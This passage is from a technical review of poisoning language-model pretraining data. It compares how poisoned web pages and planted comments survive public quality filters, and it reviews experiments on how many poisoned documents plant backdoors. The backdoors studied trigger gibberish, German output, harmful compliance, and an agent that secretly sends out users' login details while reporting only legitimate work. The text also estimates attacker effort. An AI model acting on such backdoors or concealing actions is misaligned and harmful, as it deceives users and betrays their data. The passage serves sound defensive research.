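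Earlier fine-tuning results were weaker. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model Yi-1.5-9b mention chosen names more often. One pass over the poisoned data had little effect, so they tried up to five. More passes generally strengthened the effect, though it sometimes shrank from one pass to the next, and the names still appeared less than 10% more often.

Studies of image models have found that duplication can strengthen or weaken poisoning. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), researchers poisoned the training data of image generators and found that poisoning duplicated images instead of randomly chosen ones raised both measures of unwanted output by 0.3 to 4 percentage points. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a single poisoned image gave image classifiers a test error of 54.8%. With 100 or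 500 copies of that image, the error fell to 41.1%, and the researchers concluded that an attacker needs varied poisoned images.

It seems reasonable to assume that repeating a document in a language model's web training data has some effect, but possibly less than adding a new one. In the example, 500 pages used four times each would then count as somewhere between 500 and 2,000 different pages.

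### If the count decides, and if the fraction does

Whether filtering makes poisoning easier depends partly on whether a successful attack requires a certain number of poisoned documents during training or a certain share of the text. The next table uses the same pool of 240 trillion tokens with 1,000 poisoned pages, and again assumes that half of those pages survive filtering.

| Training run | Readings of poisoned pages | Poison fraction, compared with the raw pool |
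|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens of the raw pool | About 8 | The same |
| The whole raw pool, once | 1,000 | The same |
| 2 trillion tokens of the filtered corpus | 250 | 30 times as high |
| The whole filtered corpus, once | 500 | 30 times as high |
| The whole filtered corpus, four times | 2,000 (500 different pages) | 30 times as high |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, the length of the run makes no difference. All three runs on the filtered corpus are equally exposed, and both runs on the raw pool are much safer. Filtering then helps the attacker whenever it removes a smaller share of the poison than of the ordinary text.

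If the count of poisoned pages matters, rather than their fraction, the effect of filtering depends on what the developer would have trained on without it. For a developer who would have trained on the whole pool, filtering halves the number of poisoned pages. For one who can afford only 2 trillion tokens either way, it raises the number from 8 to 250. Nearly every developer has a fixed budget like this, because few could pay to train on 240 trillion tokens. With a fixed budget, the count and the fraction change by the same factor, *s*/*r*, so the developer can judge a filter by comparing *s* with *r*, without knowing whether the count or the fraction matters.

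The difference between the fraction and the count of poisoned pages becomes important when the token budget changes. Suppose a developer trains a larger model on ten times as many tokens and, following Mizrahi and colleagues, keeps the top 30% of the text instead of the top 3%. The filtered corpus also becomes ten times as large, so the model is trained on the same share of it. A poisoned page that passes both cut-offs is just as likely to be in the training text as before, but the poison fraction is a tenth of what it was. If an attack's success depends on the fraction, looser filtering has made the larger model much safer against this kind of page. If it depends on the count, looser filtering has made no difference against this kind of page, and it has also let in pages that the stricter cut-off would have removed.

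Removing the filter would lower the enrichment ratio to 1, but it would also let every poisoned page into the corpus. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text on the larger samples only after several passes, so a developer who trained that way would expose the model to each poisoned page several times.

Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate a lot of junk. They added documents with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these additions than without them. But unlike scrambled text, poison usually contains a consistent false message that a model can learn. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France from enough documents that state it.

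They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl, based on a small check in which they searched for documents related to exam questions and asked a language model whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The check covers mistakes that people published unintentionally, on subjects where most pages are right. A few hundred poisoned pages among 200 billion documents would also be extremely rare, but that would not protect a model trained on them if the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned pages rather than their share of the corpus.

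## Tests that run text through the published filters

The enrichment ratio depends on how often poisoned pages survive filtering, and three studies published in 2026 measured survival by running text through public filters. They tested very different kinds of text: ordinary pages rewritten to look like Wikipedia, the output of tools built to spoil training data, and comments that researchers planted in stored copies of real web pages.

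### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Changing only a page's style can get it past an educational filter, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb as Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on Nvidia's web corpus.

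| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Failing pages that pass after rewriting (cut-off of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Its abstract gives about 7% of all the evaluated documents for FineWeb-Edu, while the main text gives 6%. The main text also leaves unclear whether the percentages are shares of all 100,000 pages or only of those that scored 2 or less before rewriting. The two readings differ little because the filter that Penedo and colleagues built rejects about 91% of FineWeb, so 6% of the failing pages is 5.5% of all pages.

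This filter normally keeps only about 9% of its input, so rescuing six or seven percent of failing pages by rewriting them would raise the share that passes to about 15%. That gives an enrichment ratio of about 1.7 for pages whose authors only adopt the style. (This treats shares of tokens as shares of pages, and ignores any pages that rewriting pushed below the cut-off.) Rewriting is less useful to an author who needs one particular failing page to pass, since it rescues only about one in 15.

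The effect varied a lot between pages. A review of tea with chocolate chips rose from 0.52 to 2.76, and a blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code already scored 4.17 and hardly changed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

Part of the problem is the ratings the classifier was trained on. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages, using the same instructions that Penedo and colleagues had given Llama. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a newer Llama model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most when the pages were rewritten, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

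Qwen was given no scores and made only one attempt per page. The experiment therefore measures what somebody without the classifier could achieve, knowing only that the filter favours educational text. An attacker with the classifier could generate several versions of a page and keep the highest-scoring one. This should work more often, but it was not tested. The experiment also used ordinary pages rather than poisoned ones.

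### Code and text with deliberate errors

Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers use software that feeds the crawlers junk. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three such tools through their own reproductions of public curation recipes. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with errors in them, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word according to what followed the previous words in a sample text, so the result reads like English for a few words at a time. Iocaine's pages contain little except titles, strings of words and links.

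The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. Three annotators checked 322 of these by hand for false facts, invented or misused functions and broken logic. They found at least one such fault in 69.6% of the text and 66.5% of the code.

The recipe behind StarCoder2, a family of open code models, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. The enrichment ratio is therefore 0.99, meaning that filtering leaves the share of this poison almost unchanged. The recipe removes files such as near-duplicates, automatically generated files and those with very long lines, but it does not check whether a program works. Among the audited files that it kept, 65.2% were faulty, only slightly below the share before filtering.

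People also publish plenty of faulty code by accident, and the annotators did not audit ordinary GitHub files for comparison. StarCoder2's makers took their code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would have to upload the Poison Fountain code to a repository before it could enter such a corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the Poison Fountain code, so how much harm it would do is unknown.

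For text, the team reproduced the filtering recipes of FineWeb, DCLM and C4. C4 is an older web corpus with simpler rules. The baseline was 1,904 raw pages from six Common Crawl snapshots taken in 2026.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
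| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Dividing the first row by the raw pages' row gives enrichment ratios for Poison Fountain text of 1.5 under FineWeb, 3.3 under C4 and 0.5 under DCLM. Most of the apparent enrichment comes from language filtering, because only 28.1% of the raw pages are in English and all three recipes remove the rest. Among raw pages that pass the language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4. Measured against those pages, the ratios fall to 0.4 for FineWeb and 1.1 for C4. So among English pages, FineWeb's recipe reduces the share of Poison Fountain text, and C4's leaves it about the same.

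The DCLM ratio is much less reliable because so few documents passed: one of the 968 Poison Fountain texts (0.1%) and three or four of the 1,904 raw pages (0.2%). The reproduction also seems stricter than the original, which kept about 1.5% of the documents in its pool. At that rate, about 29 of the raw pages would have passed. Web pages from 2026 may differ from the older ones in DCLM's pool, but even among pages that FineWeb had already accepted, only 1.2% passed. The original recipe might therefore let through more than 0.1% of Poison Fountain texts.

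Nepenthes pages survived the DCLM reproduction about ten times as often as raw pages, even though they make no sense. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language, since 99.6% of Nepenthes pages pass the language check, against 24.3% of raw pages. That difference in pass rates accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining gap could be chance, given how few raw pages survived.

### Why DCLM's classifier and the full recipe disagree

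Zhang and colleagues scored documents with DCLM's classifier alone, skipping the recipe's earlier steps. It rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. On its own, the classifier would give an enrichment ratio of 3.8, but the full recipe kept almost none of the Poison Fountain text.

One rule, applied before the classifier, accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. It is part of a standard set of checks called the Gopher rules, and it requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. Of 50 sampled texts, 41 were written as technical documentation, which tends to contain many standalone numbers and symbols.

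The rule does not detect the errors in the text. FineWeb's recipe, which includes the same rule, kept only 0.3% of 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation and 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written in that style. C4's recipe, which has no Gopher rules, kept about half of each.

DCLM's classifier may well favour technical documentation, the format that the rule removes. Li and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise instructions with answers, and simple explanations, which technical documentation resembles more than the average web page does. If so, the rule removes the texts that would score highest before the classifier can score them. Much of the remainder is written as news, which often gets through FineWeb because FineWeb has no classifier, but may look too much like ordinary web text to pass DCLM's. Zhang and colleagues do not report classifier scores for each type of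 text, so this is only a plausible explanation for why FineWeb keeps 13.0% and DCLM keeps 0.1%.

DCLM's classifier rated 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the cut-off, although the output consists of word strings and links. In the full recipe, the language check removed 93.9% of these pages and the Gopher rules removed the rest, so none reached the classifier. The classifier had little chance to learn that such pages are bad, because RefinedWeb's rules had already removed most of them from its negative examples. A developer who used the classifier without the earlier filters could end up with a lot of junk, and an attacker who tested a page only against the classifier could greatly overestimate its chance of passing the full recipe.

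FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than real web pages from FineWeb, 1.21 against 1.14. Both averages are far below the cut-off of 3, though averages alone don't show how many pages would pass. The 0.07-point gap is small compared with the 0.30 points that Wikipedia-style rewriting added in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment.

A page that scores high on one of these two classifiers may not score high on the other. *Nemotron-CC* compared the pages that each classifier selected from a 2021 snapshot and found that only 368 web domains were in the top 1,000 for both. Nvidia's team therefore combined classifiers so that its corpus could include good pages that a single classifier would miss. A poisoned page can likewise get into the corpus through more than one classifier.

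### How page format affects survival

Zhang and colleagues found pages from a blogger's home-made tarpit in Common Crawl. The text on these pages came from a Markov generator, yet 69.1% of them survived FineWeb's recipe. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the page layout, filled it with nonsense from a generator trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose, and changed one feature of the format at a time.

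FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, and 16.4% without the full stops. C4's filters kept 49.2% and 7.4%. This is roughly what a reader of FineWeb's published rules would expect, because one rule drops pages on which too few lines end in punctuation. But an attacker would hardly need to read the rules to satisfy this one, since people normally end paragraphs with full stops.

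The effect of other changes depended on the recipe. Raising the number of links on a page from 5 to 60 made no difference under FineWeb, whose extraction tool discarded the links, but cut survival under C4 to 28.6%. Shorter paragraphs reduced survival under FineWeb from 91.9% to 0.3% but raised it under DCLM from zero to 4.4%. An attacker who adjusts a page's format to suit one recipe may therefore make the page less likely to survive another.

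Some results also depended on the sample text. C4's blocked-word list rejected about half of the pages because the Victorian scientists had written about sexual selection. When the team trained the generator on modern web text instead, 96.7% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters.

### Poison from published attacks

Errors in Poison Fountain's output might have little effect on a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three attacks that other researchers had shown to work. One uses film reviews to put a backdoor in a text classifier, another uses source code to put one in a code-completion model, and the third uses chat data to make a chatbot give harmful answers when it sees a trigger. They paired each poisoned document with its clean original and ran both through the filters.

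| Attack | Number of pairs | Difference in survival, full recipes | Difference in survival, individual filters applied in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 445 | None | 3.4 points lower |
| Source code | 180 | Up to 3.3 points lower | None |
| Chat data | 2,000 | From 5.9 points lower to 6.4 points higher | 4.6 points higher |

The loss of 3.4 points for the film reviews came entirely from a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. An out-of-place trigger makes a sentence less predictable. The recipes the team reproduced do not include this filter and passed the poisoned reviews as often as the clean ones.

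When the Gopher rules were applied alone, poisoned source code passed 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points more often than the clean versions, because the added material made short documents longer.

These results do not give survival rates for poisoned web pages. The original researchers designed the attacks for smaller, specialised training sets, and film reviews are much shorter than most pages in a web corpus. A six-point difference would also matter much more if only a tenth of the clean documents survived than if nine tenths did. The comparison does show that adding a working backdoor to a text does not always make these filters more likely to remove it.

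### Comments planted on other people's pages

A poisoner does not need a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's page would end up in a corpus built with Dolma 3's recipe. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of web pages with comments. The team detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot taken in late 2025. The second is the share of planted comments that remain after a program extracts the text from the page. To measure it, the team replaced real comments in the stored pages with questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair. The team posted nothing on live websites. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

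The third number is the share of pages that then passed the filters. Dolma 3's general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, its English filters kept 40.4% of those, and its quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoors. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to make about 190,000 attempts to get that many into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

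This calculation counts each randomly chosen page as an attempt, but 96.6% of those pages have no comments. A sensible poisoner would skip them, and would then need to post only about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive.

Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate suggests. In a separate count in the study, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Site owners also delete spam, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites may block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show.

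Deduplication could matter even more. It had no effect in this test, but the test pages came from a single snapshot. Dolma 3's deduplication covered more than a decade of snapshots and removed three quarters of the documents that reached it. If Common Crawl has stored a page many times, deduplication might keep an older version without the planted comment. If planted comments disappeared at the same rate as other documents, the poisoner would need to plant four times as many.

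Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 documents (0.067%). The comparison is a little misleading, because poisoning 0.13% of Common Crawl would require trying to poison every page.

Filtering does not seem to concentrate this kind of poison. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, a ratio of 0.76. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Dolma 3's filters keep about 9% of web pages in general, excluding the effect of deduplication. Relative to that rate, the enrichment ratio for planted comments is about 0.6, before accounting for comments lost in extraction.

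The team made a similar estimate for automatically placed adverts and found that they would not work. Of more than a million advert slots on stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that fill them. None of the slots contained a text advert.

### Revising comments against the filters

Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could improve a comment's chances of survival by running it through the public filters and revising it. GPT-4.1 played the attacker and had a goal, such as spreading a false scientific claim, smearing a public figure or confusing future models about which company made them. After it wrote a comment, the team put the comment on a simulated page and ran the page through extraction and filtering. GPT-4.1 then used the results to revise the comment. Survival did not rise significantly over several rounds.

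This is the most direct test so far of how much access to the filters helps an attacker. The result suggests that it helps very little, but adding a short comment is a poor way to measure this, because a comment barely changes a long page's score and cannot turn a Spanish page into an English one. Even if GPT-4.1 had found wording that got every page past the quality classifier, survival would have risen only from 5.5% to 11.6%, because the earlier filters would still have removed the same pages.

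The planted comments also had little room for improvement. GPT-4.1 writes fluent English on the first attempt, and natural comments survive only slightly more often. In one example from the paper, the page's quality score was about 300 times the cut-off for its topic, so better wording could not have helped it.

A stronger test would give the attacker a whole page to write and use poison that the filter normally rejects, such as gibberish, since an attacker gains nothing from access to a filter that already passes the text. The most useful comparison would be between attackers with no access to the filter, attackers who see only its decisions, and attackers who have the exact model, all with the same number of attempts. Lowd and Meek did something similar for spam. The difference in how often each attacker's poison survives would measure how much publishing the filter helps.

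The test should use full recipes, because the results for Poison Fountain and Iocaine show how misleading a classifier can be by itself. It should include a recipe that none of the attackers has seen, to show whether practice on public filters helps them get past private ones. It would also need a large sample. If a recipe keeps one document in a thousand, 968 documents are too few to distinguish a successful attack from luck. Finally, the test would have to include training a model on the altered pages, since text added to get a page past the filter might also weaken the poison.

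Comment attacks would need a different test, because knowing the recipe might help an attacker choose pages more than words. Graf and colleagues mention that attackers could use the published details of open corpora to pick their targets, but they did not measure the effect. It could be large, because the filters remove about 94% of the pages with planted comments, mostly for reasons unrelated to the comment. An attacker who could predict which pages would pass might raise the survival rate by a factor of up to 18.

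### Rewriting pages after filtering

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, to improve the prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | Pages | What the team looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
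|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish that follows a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | 310 | The repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers that follow a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting the text with a model removed about 99% of the gibberish triggers but left nearly two thirds of the false claims. Rephrasing is meant to preserve a paragraph's meaning, including any false claims. A trigger is usually a meaningless string of characters, which the model will probably drop or correct.

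The harmful answers survived 70.0% of the time, usually without the trigger. A model trained on these pages might still learn to give harmful answers, but it would be unlikely to learn to give them only in response to the trigger. Ordinary safety testing would then be more likely to detect them.

If a developer rewrote every page, planting 250 comments would take about 290,000 attempts for claims and about 16 million for gibberish, up from 190,000. This assumes that gibberish comments pass the earlier filters as often as the questions and answers that Graf and colleagues tested. The figure of 250 comes from backdoor experiments, and shifting a model's answers toward a planted claim may take a different number of documents.

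The order of filtering and rewriting also matters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote pages only after filtering them. Rewriting first would still remove most triggers, but it would also improve the style of poor pages, which raises their scores. Some pages that the filter would otherwise have rejected would then enter the corpus with most of their false claims intact.

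## Training experiments on whether count or fraction decides

A poisoned page that gets past the filters does harm only if it changes the model trained on it. To find out how many pages that takes, researchers mix known amounts of poison into training data and test the resulting model. The difficulty is varying the number of poisoned documents independently of their share of the data.

### Poison measured as a percentage

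Until 2025, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which they believed was the first study to poison the pretraining of language models of this kind. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from an early version of Dolma, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens.

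The experiments covered four attacks, each tested on its own set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which could expose private instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted beliefs, such as that one brand of printer is better than another.

The team then turned the models into chatbots with post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained the models first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and in some models it worked on every prompt. The backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable effect after post-training. With the trigger present, those models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful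 answers. The researchers suggest that models trained on so little text may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour.

Because the gibberish backdoor worked so well, the team repeatedly cut the share of poison by a factor of ten. The backdoor was still clearly effective at 0.001% of the tokens, or one million out of 100 billion.

That result implies that an attacker on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would need 150 million tokens of poison if the fraction decides, but that one million would still be enough if the count decides. The experiment can't show which one decides, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so cutting the fraction to a tenth also cut the count to a tenth.

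### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of count from that of fraction by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. This gave eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which produced 72 models.

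Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data. To test a model, they had it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

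No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but every model learned it from 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The next table compares a few of the runs. Souly and colleagues report the shares in the second and last rows, and the other two are calculated from their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

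| Model and training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 600 million parameters, 24 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The first and third rows are the best evidence that the poisoned fraction does not decide whether the attack works. In models of the same size, the attack failed at 0.0028% and worked at 0.0018%. No fixed percentage threshold fits both results, but a threshold between 100 and 250 documents fits all four rows.

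The timing is also consistent with the number of poisoned documents, rather than their fraction, deciding whether an attack works. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of every size learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text by then.

One plausible reason is that ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger, so training on much more of it does little to directly correct the model's learned response to the trigger. The added text may still weaken the association by changing the model's weights in general.

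### How constant is "near-constant"?

Three document counts make a coarse test. The true minimum could have been 101 documents for one model and 250 for another, so the results allow it to grow up to 2.5-fold while the data grew 43-fold. If the minimum grew as a power of the amount of data, that power could be at most about 0.24:

log 2.5 / log 43 ≈ 0.24

At that rate, a model trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's mix would need about 535 poisoned documents instead of 250. Souly and colleagues do not make this estimate, and the trend may not continue beyond their largest run. If it does, the difference missed by using coarse counts is small for an attacker.

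A bigger uncertainty is that the models grew along with their data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poison, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. At a fixed model size they varied the clean data only fourfold, and those results allow the number of poisoned documents needed to grow with the amount of clean data raised to a power as high as 0.66. Extrapolating at that power from their 2-billion-parameter model, whose longest run was about 80 billion tokens, gives up to 4,300 documents at 5.93 trillion tokens. That would still be a minute share of the corpus, but 17 times as many documents as if the number needed stayed constant.

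The older experiment suggests the real figure is lower. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 166 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues never went above about 40. In the older study, the gibberish backdoor was clearly effective from one million poison tokens, only 2.4 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their poison differently and the older study tested its models after post-training. Still, a small model trained on a lot of clean text does not seem to have needed vastly more poison.

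### A backdoor that switches to German

Gibberish might be an unusually easy behaviour to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model continue an English text in German. To save computing power, they resumed the training of an existing model instead of training new ones from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models released with saved copies from many points in training, and started from a copy about halfway through.

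They trained it for 300 more steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the text poisoned. Each step processed 1,024 passages, so the model received about 300 poisoned passages at the lowest rate and about 15,000 at the highest. Models trained on the same number of poisoned passages had similar attack success rates, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in.

These poison fractions are much higher than those in the main experiment. The runs therefore show that the count also predicts success at high fractions, but they add no evidence about very low ones.

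In separate runs, the team varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches occurred (every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch). For a given number of poisoned passages, the frequency made little difference. A higher share made the attack less efficient, but even at 10%, a poisoned batch held about 100 poisoned passages. An attacker with a few hundred pages in a web corpus would rarely have two in the same batch. Developers shuffle their data for other reasons, and if shuffling affects such an attack at all, it probably helps the attacker by spreading the pages out.

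The team also tested whether long training on clean text protects a model. They took copies of Pythia from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end, and trained each on batches made entirely of poison. After four batches at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), all three had learned the backdoor well. The last copy had no visible protection, though it had seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

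### What further training removes

Backdoors slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training several German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at the start. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

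Poisoned pages in a web corpus usually turn up throughout training, so the run doesn't end with a long stretch of clean data to weaken a backdoor. A developer could add such a stretch with a strictly filtered final phase like DCLM's, which might weaken the backdoor if no poisoned pages passed the stricter cut-off.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, a method they call simulated alignment. The attack success rate on a poisoned version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, fell below 30% after 100 such examples. On poisoned Pythia models, it fell almost to zero after 2,000.

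This case is easy for the defender because the team knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and chose examples to correct it. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples so precisely. Backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests are an exception, because developers already train chatbots to refuse such requests. That may be another reason why the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared in the 2024 experiment while the gibberish one remained.

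Post-training may not remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Hubinger and his colleagues inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so the paper does not show that backdoors from a few hundred pretraining documents would last as well.

### A hundred times as much clean data

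Varying the amount of clean data a hundredfold without changing the model took too much compute in pretraining, but it is feasible in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, on training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data.

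The clean data included harmless chat and, for each poisoned example, a harmful question that the model should refuse. The runs therefore held the number of both poisoned and refusal examples constant across dataset sizes. An attacker who can only add web pages has no control over the refusal examples.

The German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result without such pairs. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

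Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that fits the Llama results. With *n* examples in total, of which *k* are poisoned, they found

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

As *k* grows, the exponent approaches zero and the attack success rate approaches 86%. More data lowers the rate only slightly. According to the formula, an attacker facing a dataset of 100,000 examples needs three or four more poisoned examples than one facing 1,000. The team warns that other formulas might fit as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one, so the formula is a poor guide to datasets far larger than those it came from.

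The number of poisoned examples needed for an attack to succeed also depended on how the developer trained the model. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. For Llama, the order of the data mattered, and poison scattered throughout the dataset worked best. The effect of poison at the beginning mostly faded during the clean training that followed. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples, but not if the learning rate had shrunk towards zero by then, as it does in many training runs.

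These differences are much larger than the effect of a hundredfold increase in clean data. A fixed number of poisoned documents is therefore a reasonable summary of what one attack requires under one way of training, but that number can change severalfold when a developer changes settings unrelated to security.

### Tasks that need more poison, or less

The most demanding backdoor so far needed about a thousand poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other programs. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B so that, when the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, it carried out the user's request but also ran a command that would send the user's login details to an attacker, and mentioned only the legitimate work in its replies.

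The team made 161 training runs, independently varying the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) and harmless ones (795 to 3,181). They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of the prompts containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Many of the runs with about 1,000 or more did.

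This supports the count over the fraction as the deciding factor. A run with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 harmless examples has a poison fraction of 24%, about half the fraction that failed in the smallest dataset. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped their runs by fraction, they found no steady relationship between fraction and success. But they varied the amount of harmless data only fourfold, and poison made up a large part of the dataset in every run near the threshold. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about poison fractions like those of a web corpus.

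Near the threshold, whether a model learned the backdoor depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of examples but different random seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training errors were almost identical, so developers could not have used them to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

The fraction did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the harmless ones, 31 of 36 models with the backdoor ran the malicious command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Ordinary text always far outnumbers the poison in a web corpus, so an attacker there gets this advantage without extra effort.

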